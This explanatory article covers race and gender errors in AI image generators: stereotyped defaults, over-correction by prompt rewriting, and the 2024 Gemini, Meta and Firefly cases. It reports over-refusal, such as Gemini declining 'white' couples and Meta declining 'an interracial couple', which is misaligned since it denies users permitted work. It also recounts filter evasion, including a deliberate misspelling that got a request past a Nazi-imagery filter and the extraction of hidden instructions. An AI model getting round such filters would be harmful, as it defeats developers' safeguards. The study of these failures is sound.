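# Race and gender errors in AI-generated images of people, and why developers handle them as they do

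## How an image generator decides what a person looks like

A text-to-image model is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and the freely available Stable Diffusion brought such models to a wide public in 2022, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now include them. Users often request pictures of people, and the same process leads the models to get race and gender wrong in two opposite ways. Given a prompt such as "a doctor", a model tends to return the same kind of person repeatedly, often a stereotype. Developers have tried to correct this, but their corrections have sometimes changed a person's race or gender when the historical context or the user had already determined it, as happened with Gemini in February 2024.

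### From words to picture

Most image generators of the early 2020s are diffusion models. Training one takes a vast number of captioned pictures. The training program adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the system starts with only noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) describes image generation as two functions. The first, $e = f(u; s)$, turns the user's prompt $u$ into an embedding $e$, a long list of numbers that encodes what the words mean. The system prompt $s$ contains hidden instructions that the developer supplies alongside the user's prompt. Older generators don't have one. The second, $x = g(e, \epsilon)$, turns the embedding and a fresh sample of noise $\epsilon$ into the image $x$.

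The noise changes on every run, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Researchers can therefore run the prompt "a doctor" several hundred times and count how often each kind of person appears. The most common kind is the model's default.

Generators inside chat models work differently. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new generator, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes as an autoregressive model embedded in the chat model itself. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) An autoregressive model produces each piece of its output based on the pieces before it, as a chat model does when writing text. The newsletter Interconnects AI's best guess was that GPT-4o generates patches of the image from top left to bottom right, then passes the rough version to a diffusion model for finishing. By April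 2026, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a "thinking mode" could also reason about a short prompt and search the web. These systems can now determine more about who is in the picture in text, before they start drawing.

### Why the model has to pick someone

In English, a writer can mention a nurse without giving the nurse's gender, age or race, but a photograph of the nurse's face can't leave them out. A prompt is underspecified if it leaves race and gender open, and specified if the user's words or historical fact settle them. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argued that a model given an underspecified prompt will probably fall back on correlations in its training data. For example, they expected the prompt "a boss addressing workers" to produce a masculine boss.

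They saw two ways around this. A system could keep the picture as vague as the words, for example by showing a stick figure or someone from behind. Or it could return a set of pictures of different people, which they thought more workable in most cases. The second option doesn't specify what range of people the set should cover, and it is little help to a user who wants one portrait.

The training data therefore matters a great deal, and good counts exist for one large collection. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. They labelled nearly 200 million human figures by perceived gender and race, meaning what a viewer or classifier assigns from looks alone. About 42% of the figures were labelled as men and 35% as women. About 28% were labelled as white, roughly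 four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the figures.

Girrbach and colleagues then checked whether such counts predict what a model generates. For each of a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the images whose captions contained the word and that showed people of only one gender, then calculated the share showing women. They compared this with the share of women in images generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion, using 100 usable images per category where they could. A linear fit on the caption-based share explained 64% of the variation in the generated share for one version and 63% for the other. That is a lot for such a crude predictor, especially as Stable Diffusion was trained on a larger, related dataset. The results for race were inconclusive because too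 few captions paired these words with people who were not white. Race defaults probably arise the same way, but the direct evidence is about gender.

People who write captions tend to mention what is unusual. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that captions in the training data state the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Images captioned "mechanic" with no gender stated therefore show mostly men, and a higher proportion of men than images of mechanics overall.

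In Seshadri and colleagues' engineer example, women appear in 25% of the training images but only 10% of the generated ones, so the model seems to exaggerate the imbalance. They measured exaggeration as $|G-50|-|T-50|$, where $G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in generated and training images, which gives $40-25=15$ points for engineers. But women also make up just 10% of the training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender, and compared with those images the exaggeration is zero. Across 62 occupations, the average fell from 12.57 points to 8.66 when they left out captions that mention gender, and to 4.35 when they also limited the comparison to captions worded like the prompts. If this is right, adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" might do little to change the images someone gets by typing "an engineer".

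Newer systems have a second source of defaults, the language model that interprets the prompt. Park and colleagues compared four generators that use one with four that don't, and found the first group more skewed at every level of prompt detail. The two groups differ in other ways too, so that comparison alone can't show that the language model is the cause. They got stronger evidence by removing the system prompt, which weakened the gender associations in the embeddings of neutral job titles. When they decoded the embeddings back into words, they found gendered terms that no user had typed, though these matched the people in the finished images only 64% of the time.

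### Where a developer can step in

A diversity intervention is any step a developer adds to make the people in generated images more varied. Developers can apply one to the training data, during further training, or to the prompt. They can also block prompts and finished images, usually for reasons unrelated to variety.

Training data is the first influence on who appears in generated images, and filtering it for safety can change who appears even when the filter targets something else. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes training two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy generated more men than women, while the second generated almost only men.

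A count of caption words supported this finding. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected two causes. The web may show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the filter itself may have been more likely to flag pictures of women. The filter was also deliberately overinclusive. It removed about 5% of the whole dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

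The remedy was to give the surviving images unequal weight in training. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a set with equal numbers of each, so two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Counting each remaining dog photo twice restores the balance. For real images, a classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered set, and the odds became its weight. A picture with a probability of 0.8 had odds of 4 to 1, so it counted four times. Reweighting reduced the change in both words to about 1%, but it corrected only the filter's effect, and the full data had already favoured male CEOs.

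For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and relied more on narrow ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The old filters had disproportionately removed images of women, so the change restored many of those images and reduced the model's bias against showing women. OpenAI did not quantify the improvement.

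A developer's second chance to intervene comes after the main training, when it can continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI tested its reweighting this way, on the copy of GLIDE trained on filtered data. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI acknowledged that the GPT-4o generator still overrepresented men and white people, and planned to add more diverse examples at this later stage.

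Developers can block a request before the image is generated or block the finished image afterward. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check on the request before it reaches the generator, another on the input text and images, and a last one on the finished picture before the user sees it. The earlier DALL·E 3, for example, refuses requests for a picture in the style of a living artist.

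### Rewriting "a portrait of a nurse"

The remaining intervention is prompt rewriting, in which the system automatically changes the user's prompt before making the image. This practice led to much of the later controversy. It needs no retraining, and a developer can alter it overnight.

OpenAI announced its first system-level step of this general kind in July 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender, and it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company did not explain how the technique worked, but reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

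DALL·E 3 made rewriting a routine part of every request in ChatGPT. The user talked to GPT-4, the chat model, and GPT-4 wrote the prompt that went to the image model. Part of the purpose was to make pictures more interesting by filling in detail. But early testers were getting people who were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions to call for more varied descriptions. (In a later OpenAI test on bare prompts, 86% of DALL·E 3's individuals were men. Which way the model leans seems to depend on the prompts, the version of the system, or both.)

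Suppose a user types "a portrait of a nurse". GPT-4 receives this text together with the hidden instructions. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) relays an account of those instructions as of December 2023 from Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben, who had extracted them. According to that account, image descriptions had to specify gender and ancestry, with different ancestries given "EQUAL probability". The user's prompt specifies neither, so the rule applies. GPT-4 might then write something like "A portrait of a South Asian man in his forties, working as a nurse, in pale blue scrubs, in a sunlit hospital corridor." DALL·E 3 then draws an image from that description. On the next request, the nurse might be a Black woman in her twenties. If the user had typed "a portrait of a male nurse", the gender should have stayed the same and only the ancestry varied.

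The wording here is invented, but the pattern is well documented. OpenAI illustrated the tuning with before-and-after samples for the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian". In January 2024 a developer posted a rewrite of a request about a girl named Kate cooking with friends. According to Popular AI, the children in the rewrite had become Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The equal-probability rule had disappeared by that month, according to Conitzer and Leben, but one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers still revises image prompts and returns the new text in a field named "revised_prompt".

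The scheme depends on the language model recognizing when a prompt is open, and early versions of DALL·E 3 often got this wrong. In one example OpenAI published, the model rewrote a request about tiny potato kings and added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman to the potato citizens. Even an appropriate addition can affect more than the person it describes. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man and the blurred background.

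OpenAI also tested a second rewriting pass by another language model. On its internal score for the behaviour it wanted, untuned instructions reached 60.8 and tuned instructions reached 64.0. Adding the second pass brought the score as high as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone to keep the system simple and fast.

### Three different errors

Complaints about race and gender in generated images often run together three failures that need different evidence.

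A stereotyped default is a failure on prompts that leave a person's appearance unspecified. If a generator produces a young woman nearly every time for "a portrait of a nurse", no single picture is wrong, and the fault is visible only when someone counts how many of the images in a batch show young women.

Over-correction occurs when a diversity intervention takes effect even though the prompt or history already determines a person's race or gender. A single picture can show the error, as when a user asks for a male nurse and gets a woman. OpenAI has tested for a version of this with prompts such as "The founding fathers", which names no race but refers to people whose race is known. DALL·E 3 showed the expected people 92% of the time and the GPT-4o generator 97%. If a user explicitly asks for something that contradicts history, OpenAI wants the model to follow the user, so an unhistorical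 picture isn't always an error.

Over-refusal means declining a request that the developer's own rules allow. Under most rules, "a portrait of a white nurse" is such a request. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, on subjects from privacy to violence, and tested several generators on a sample of them. Generators that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the layers around the image model. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about individual privacy through the developer interface and 88% through ChatGPT.

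OpenAI's 2025 tests showed the same trade-off. On prompts from hostile testers, letting the chat model refuse requests on top of the other blocks raised the share of outputs within policy from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that were not refused from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the latter share fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%, so ordinary users were probably wrongly refused much less often. Cheng and colleagues reduced refusals by rewriting harmless prompts to get them past the filters, but the rewriting often changed what the prompts meant.

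## The Gemini failure of February 2024 and similar cases

Google's Gemini made two of these errors at once, over-correction and over-refusal, within about three weeks of gaining the ability to draw people. On 1 February 2024, Google announced that its chat assistant, Bard, could make images for free in most countries, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). The images came from Google's text-to-image model, Imagen 2. Google renamed the assistant Gemini later that month. Google had been more careful with the first Imagen. According to the Associated Press, its researchers declined to release a public demo in 2022, partly because they worried about bias and cultural exclusion.

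### What users posted

Some of the early complaints were about prompts with no historical subject. In the week of 19 February, a former Google employee posted on X Gemini's results for prompts such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman" and "generate a picture of an American woman". Nearly all the women appeared to be people of colour.

These results are hard to classify because neither prompt states a race and women of colour live in both countries. The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) contrasted them with historical prompts: an all-white set makes sense for German soldiers of 1943, but for "an American woman" it is less clear how a few invented portraits should represent a varied population.

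Over-correction was much clearer in images of historical figures, whose race and gender were already known. An X user who posted as John L. typed "Generate an image of a 1943 German Solidier". According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the misspelling was deliberate and got the request past filters that would otherwise have blocked Nazi imagery. The pictures appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Other users posted nonwhite Vikings and US Founding Fathers, and Quartz described a post in which the prompt "image of a pope" had produced a female pope and a Black pope.

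Asking for accuracy doesn't seem to have helped. One user, who identified as a Google research engineer, requested "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". According to Quartz, the results were racially diverse and included a woman, and Gemini's accompanying text mentioned accuracy and inclusivity together. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduced a post from another user who had pressed Gemini for more accurate images of the Founding Fathers and got less accurate ones. Two posts are limited evidence, but if they are typical, users could not fix the images with the usual remedy of a more precise prompt.

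The screenshots may not show how Gemini typically responded, because its output varied from run to run and people share the most striking pictures. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the Black female Founding Father or the Black and Asian German soldiers. Reporters also had little time to run their own tests, because Google switched the feature off within days.

The Verge got there in time, on 21 February, and its results were mixed:

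- On a desktop computer, Gemini refused to show German soldiers of the Nazi period. A colleague of the reporter got the mobile app to accept a version of the prompt, and the pictures had the same fault as the ones on X.
- The prompt "a US senator from the 1800s" returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, in a list that Gemini's own text described as "diverse". The first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922.
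- The prompt "the Founding Fathers" returned almost exclusively white men.
- Gemini refused one reporter's request for Vikings but answered another's.

So the evidence for the soldiers and the senators goes beyond screenshots. Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers, probably the most cited example, were roughly accurate in The Verge's test. The posted images may still be genuine, because Google had announced that day that it was already working on the problem, and a fault that appears in some runs can easily be absent from one test. The only evidence for the popes and the medieval king is users' posts.

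### The refusals

Users also complained that Gemini would not draw white people on request. The best documented example used the template "Generate a glamour shot of a [ethnicity] couple". According to Engadget, Gemini produced pictures for "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African" but declined for "white", citing the danger of perpetuating harmful stereotypes about ethnicities or skin tones. Google later gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that Gemini should follow exactly, so refusals like this one were mistakes by the company's own standard.

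The evidence here is thinner than for the historical images. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* urged scepticism about claims that went beyond historical figures, because its reporter could not replicate them. I would not give the failed replication much weight, because Gemini was already declining every request in the one test the article describes.

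The article also mentioned journalists who had seen Gemini refuse requests for both Black and white people, which would suggest that it was overly cautious about words for race in general. The couples template suggests a narrower problem with the word "white". None of these reports gives refusal counts over many runs of matched prompts, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### The pause and Google's explanation

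Google partly apologized in its first statement, on 21 February. It conceded inaccuracies in historical images but defended the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures as generally a good thing, because people around the world use the product. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep this approach for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and tune it further for historical ones. The next day, Google paused the generation of all images of people.

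On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which named two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive.

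The tuning for range explains the images of senators and soldiers, and the growing caution explains why Gemini refused to show the couple. Raghavan still supported the aim behind the tuning. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want to see several ethnicities, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get one. By Google's account, Gemini failed to distinguish underspecified prompts like the first from specified prompts like the second.

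Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant hidden instructions, prompt rewriting or further training. John L. guessed that Google had added a crude instruction to the system prompt, which would explain the pictures, but so would the other methods. It is also unclear whether the caution that developed "over time" did so before the launch or in the three weeks after it.

Raghavan also didn't identify the harmless prompts that Gemini had refused. The Associated Press tested Gemini that day, and Gemini refused to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. These refusals are weak evidence of the earlier caution, because the pause on images of people was already in force and pictures of protests normally contain people. But one reply mentioned the "trivialization of sensitive topics", which sounds more like a rule about subjects than a ban on people.

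Google's leaders were blunter in the following days, after the share price fell. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff in a memo quoted by Fortune (2024) that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Sergey Brin, a co-founder, blamed the episode mostly on a lack of thorough testing, in a video also reported by Fortune (2024). His explanation is plausible, because The Verge found the fault with only a few obvious historical prompts, and a test set with a few dozen of them would very likely have caught it before launch. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, suspected that Google's engineers had lacked the resources to handle the problem with care, according to Popular Science.

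Critics who saw ideology in the images were asking why Google chose that tuning, but inadequate testing explains only how the fault reached the public.

### When images of people came back

Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the feature returned. About six months later, in August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that a new model, Imagen 3, would again generate images of people, at first only in English and for customers on the paid Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. None of these limits concerns race or history, for which Google cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The announcement included no results from this work, so outsiders could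 not tell from it how often the new model still put the wrong people into historical scenes.

Free users waited longer. 9to5Google reported in February 2025, a year after the pause, that the free app was starting to generate images of people. By then Google had also added the feature to Gemini in its office software, such as Docs and Slides.

Google has since become much less cautious with Gemini's image generation than it was in 2024. In June 2026 it opened a feature to eligible free users in the United States that draws on their Google Photos library, with their permission, to create images. *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) presented the feature as a way to get pictures that reflect a user's life without a long prompt. Such a system has less need to guess what a person looks like, at least when it is making a portrait of the user.

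### Meta's Imagine, in both directions

Meta's image generator, Imagine, made similar errors. On 1 March, a week after Raghavan's post, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) described tests of the tool, which Meta had built into Instagram and Facebook messages. Many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. The prompt "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women. Imagine did not respond to the word "pope", but a request for a group of popes returned Black popes.

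Axios ran these prompts itself, so the evidence doesn't depend on strangers' screenshots. Most of the results are over-corrections. The football players are harder to classify, because the prompt doesn't state a gender and Raghavan had used football players as an example of a prompt that might call for variety. That could justify including some women, but a set with only women has no gender variety.

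Several of Imagine's groups were uniform in this way, possibly because the system attached one description, such as "Asian women", to the whole prompt and so applied it to everyone in the picture. Meta did not immediately comment to Axios, and the pictures alone can't confirm this explanation.

Three days later PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) repeated some of the prompts and got more accurate pictures of the Founding Fathers and football players. PetaPixel suspected that Meta had fixed the fault over the weekend. It may have, but Axios had found errors in many of the Founding Fathers pictures, not all of them, so a few good results could also be luck. Imagine was still ignoring every request for a pope. It also blocked words including "Nazi" and "slave", which prevents some offensive pictures but also stops a teacher from illustrating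 a history lesson. Whether these blocks count as over-refusals depends on what Meta's rules allowed.

The Founding Fathers images still drew attention in July 2025. Crouse (2025) noted in *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* that a US executive order issued that month on AI bought by the federal government refers to the Gemini and Meta cases.

A month after the Axios tests, the same Meta tool drew the opposite complaint. In *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman*, published on 3 April 2024, Sato described dozens of attempts with prompts such as "Asian man and Caucasian friend" and "Asian woman with white husband". Only one returned an accurate picture of an East Asian person with a white person. The rest showed two Asian people. Sometimes a small change in wording helped, as when "Asian woman with Black friend" failed but "African American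 friend" worked better. "South Asian man with Caucasian wife" succeeded once and then failed on the next try.

Other newsrooms quickly confirmed the fault. Gizmodo tried many combinations and never got a white woman with an Asian man. Thorbecke reported in the CNN article *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* that requests for an Asian man with a white wife produced Asian couples, and a request for a Black woman with a white husband produced Black couples. After many attempts, the tool did produce a white man with a Black woman and a white man with an Asian woman. This is one of the best-supported cases on record because three newsrooms reported much the same result.

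It is also hard to classify, because the users had specified both races, so this isn't an ordinary stereotyped default, and nothing suggests a diversity intervention. The most likely explanation is that the model's learned associations overrode part of the prompt. Sato's request for an Asian woman with a Black friend returned two Asian women, while Thorbecke's request for a Black woman with an Asian friend returned two Black women. In both cases, the model gave the second person the race named first in the prompt. If that pattern is general, the model had trouble keeping two descriptions separate, and the fault wasn't limited to pairs that included a white person. Two prompts are too few to establish the pattern, and at least one request for a mixed couple, a Black Jewish man with an Asian wife, worked.

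The tool also defaulted to ordinary stereotypes in Sato's pictures. It nearly always drew "Asian" people as East Asian and light-skinned. The women were always young, though some of the men were old, and the tool added traditional clothing that the prompts hadn't mentioned.

When Thorbecke typed only "an interracial couple", the tool replied that it could not generate the image. That looks like an over-refusal, and an odd one, since about 19% of married opposite-sex couples in the United States were interracial in 2022, according to census figures Thorbecke cited. Meta answered CNN's questions by pointing to a blog post from the previous September, which described bias in generative AI as a new area of research and said user feedback would help.

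### Adobe Firefly

Adobe's Firefly is useful for comparison because Adobe trained it on stock images, openly licensed work and public domain content, whereas Google and Meta trained their models on vast amounts of online data. Adobe chose this material so that customers could use the results without worrying about copyright.

In March 2024, *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported on tests of Firefly using prompts like those that had embarrassed Google. The results were much the same. Firefly drew Black soldiers for "a picture of German soldiers in 1945", placed Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787, and produced Black Vikings. When asked for a comic book character of an old white man, it produced one picture that matched the request and three that showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

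Adobe replied that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of historical events, and conceded that the images were "inadvertently off base". The comic book prompt was neither photorealistic nor historical, so Adobe's first point doesn't apply to it. The user had stated the character's race and gender, and Firefly changed one or both in three out of four pictures, which is a clear case of over-correction.

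Firefly's behavior was not new. Albergotti found an Adobe customer who had complained in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini failure, that when asked for a comic with an elderly white man in it, Firefly kept returning one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white version. A single forum complaint would be weak evidence, but a reporter got nearly the same result from a very similar request ten months later.

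Albergotti blamed the technology rather than Google's politics because Firefly made similar errors to Gemini's, even though Adobe and Google have different cultures and used different training data. The comparison makes Google's internal culture a less convincing explanation on its own. It doesn't establish more than that, because both companies had also set out to vary the people in their pictures and may have shared assumptions about how to do it.

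Complaints about Firefly continued. According to Popular AI, a user making historical and sociological illustrations reported in September 2025 that Firefly produced unwanted mixtures of people despite explicit instructions, and a community expert on Adobe's forum described similar experiences. No controlled test supports this later report.

### Stereotyped defaults in the same period

Image generators were still making the older error of defaulting to white men while over-correction was in the news. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) describe tests of DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, in which they generated 20 images of "a successful person". All 20 showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. The rewritten prompts described tailored suits and city offices but did not mention race, gender or age, so those traits came from the image model.

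Their other prompts showed that the correction was erratic. When they typed "a group of rich people", the rewriting could add the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they typed "rich people", the rewritten prompts did not mention diversity, and ten pictures showed little of it. Baum and Villasenor concluded that the phrase "a group of" was a key trigger. Their samples were small and they inferred the rule from outside the system, but a correction that depends on a phrase rather than on meaning would miss some prompts that need it and could also alter prompts that don't, such as "a group of popes".

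Pictures of medical aid have drawn a similar complaint more than once. In October 2023 Michigan Public (2023) reported on an experiment with Midjourney, a popular commercial image generator, whose participants included Koen Peeters Grietens, an anthropologist at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. Midjourney could show Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it struggled to show the doctors treating the children. As with Meta's couples, the user had specified everyone's race, and the generator tended to produce a more familiar pattern instead. A looser prompt about doctors helping children in Africa put giraffes and elephants beside some of the Black physicians, a stereotyped default about setting rather than race.

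In late 2025 Google's newer image generator, Nano Banana Pro, drew criticism for showing white helpers in aid scenes. Where the prompt didn't specify the helper's race, this was a stereotyped default, the opposite of the error Google had apologized for in 2024.

### An altered photograph at Stanford

A dispute from September 2026 resembles these cases but may not involve a generator's error. Stanford University's housing and dining department hung a banner that showed three students in a dining hall. Billy Ramirez, one of the three students in the original photograph, compared it with the banner and found that a Black woman had taken his place. Molloy (2026) published both versions in *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising* and noted that the other two students looked thinner on the banner. According to KQED's *Stanford AI Usage, ‘Face Swaps’ on Campus Banner Sparks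 National Backlash*, the photograph was taken at a Lunar New Year celebration in 2024, and the university had used it before without changes.

Stanford confirmed that someone had used AI to alter the image, in violation of university policy, and removed the banners, according to ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race, appearances* (2026). The coverage does not identify the tool or the prompt. If an employee asked for a Black woman, the software followed its instructions and the department is responsible. If the employee asked only for a sharper or livelier picture and the tool replaced Ramirez unprompted, it changed a real person whose appearance was already clear from the photograph. Even then, it would count as over-correction only if a diversity intervention had caused the change.

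## The case that generators stereotype people and leave them out

Most research on race and gender in generated images concerns stereotyped defaults, although over-correction got most of the headlines in 2024. Fairness researchers point out that a model that developers haven't adjusted is not neutral, because its defaults come largely from captioned images on the web. They also argue that the resulting pictures often exaggerate existing inequalities, and that people who see enough of these pictures start to believe what they show.

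Critics are concerned with representational harm, which comes from portraying a group badly or leaving it out, rather than from denying its members a job, a loan or a service. This is harder to prove than harm from a biased lending model, where someone can point to the people who didn't get a loan, because nobody loses anything definite when a generator draws one more white doctor. Being left out could count as a harm in itself, but much of the argument depends on whether the pictures affect the people who see them, and the evidence for that is more limited than the evidence about the pictures.

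### Who appears when the prompt leaves it open

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 images per prompt from each model, 3,200 in total, and used the program DeepFace to label the perceived race, gender and age of the main face in each image.

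DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the people as white, and the share was nearly identical for the two models. Gemini's 1,600 images included nobody labelled Black or Asian. GPT's included 38 people labelled Black and six labelled Asian, but nobody labelled Middle Eastern. The average age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

On gender the models leaned in opposite directions:

| Prompt | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
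|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Overall, 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images were women, and 70.6% of those in GPT's were men. Pooling the models gives 61.5% women, which is far from the figure for either one. GPT's gender default also depended on the choice between words that most people would treat as interchangeable, while the racial default hardly changed from prompt to prompt. The finding about race is therefore more reliable than any single figure for GPT's gender default.

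Google and OpenAI have both tried to vary the people in their models' pictures, so Balestri's audit can't show what the training data alone would produce. Gemini's surplus of women may even come from a correction that went too far. Balestri also sent the prompts through the interfaces for software developers, where the models may behave differently than in the consumer apps.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) raised the same possibility about their own results in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*. Before the study, they registered a prediction that asking for a "color portrait photograph of a person" would produce more men than women. Instead, 73.4% of the 192 portraits from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL showed women.

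When the researchers changed the prompt from "a person" to "a competent person", the overall share of women fell to 23.4%. Stable Diffusion went from 87.5% women to none in 64 images, and DALL·E from 48.4% to 28.1%. Adding "warm" instead made almost no difference. If the researchers had tested only "a person", they would have concluded that Stable Diffusion favours women. They coded gender by hand, so classifier error can't explain these results.

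Open models show more clearly what happens without a correction, because researchers can run them on their own computers with no hidden system prompt. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The researchers generated 56,000 portraits, some from a prompt for "a person" and the rest from prompts that added an emotion.

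People aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight models, and most of the models overrepresented white people. Young Black women accounted for 1.3% of faces on average, a quarter of the share Wei and colleagues would expect from an unbiased generator. An audit that counted women and Black people separately could easily miss this shortfall.

Wei and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in Chinese and non-Chinese models, although a Chinese model might be expected to default to Chinese faces. The Chinese models showed the same biases when prompted in Chinese. Overlapping training data is a likely explanation, since developers everywhere collect images from much the same web.

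Image generators also seem to treat the United States as the default country. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared images of people, food, buildings and clothing from five open models for six countries. It reports that prompts naming no country gave results closest to those for the United States, with a similarity score of 0.892. The next closest pair, China and Korea, scored 0.888.

### Whether the pictures exaggerate real inequality

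About 78% of surgeons in the United States are men, so a model that usually draws a man for "a surgeon" may only be reflecting the workforce. Fairness researchers reply that generated images are often more skewed than the workforce.

Bloomberg's *Humans are Biased* (2023) brought this argument to a wide audience by analyzing more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images. The images showed CEOs as white men, rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges, and often showed people with dark skin as criminals or fast-food workers. The gap between the images and reality was less clear for race than for gender. More than 80% of the generated CEOs and lawyers had lighter skin, but more than 80% of Americans in those jobs are white.

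*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) describes two of the first academic audits, both from 2023. Luccioni and colleagues covered 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated throughout. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion followed historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Seshadri and colleagues report that Bianchi's team also found that stereotypes persisted when the prompt asked for the opposite.

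To see whether later models had improved, Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, covering ten historically male occupations and ten historically female ones. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in the historically female occupations, it labelled 57.6% as men.

They then compared the results with US employment figures. Women make up 92% of hair stylists in the workforce, but only 31% of those in Stable Diffusion XL's images. They make up 74% of teachers in the workforce, but 17% of those in version 2.1's images. The comparison is rougher for scientists, because the official category ranges from physicists, about 20% of whom are women, to psychologists, at about 75%. But women made up no more than 18% of the scientists generated by any version, a lower share than even among physicists.

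The title is a little too critical of the newest version Gupta and Brown tested, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On average, the share of women in its images was 20 percentage points below their share of the workforce, compared with 27 points in version 1.5 and 31 in XL. It drew a majority of women in seven of the ten historically female occupations, but it also drew 98% of pilots as men, more than any earlier version. XL and 3 Medium were both designed for larger images than the ones Gupta and Brown generated, which may have affected the results in ways that are hard to predict.

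Racial variety fell slightly between versions. DeepFace labelled 56.7% of the people from version 1.5 as white and 62.0% of those from 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown did not compare these shares with the racial makeup of the workforce, so it is hard to call them an exaggeration.

Researchers can also measure exaggeration against the model's own training data, where it shrinks when the captions resemble the prompts. In Seshadri and colleagues' strictest test, which used the training captions themselves as prompts, the average exaggeration was only 0.68 points, so the model was mostly reproducing what it had learned.

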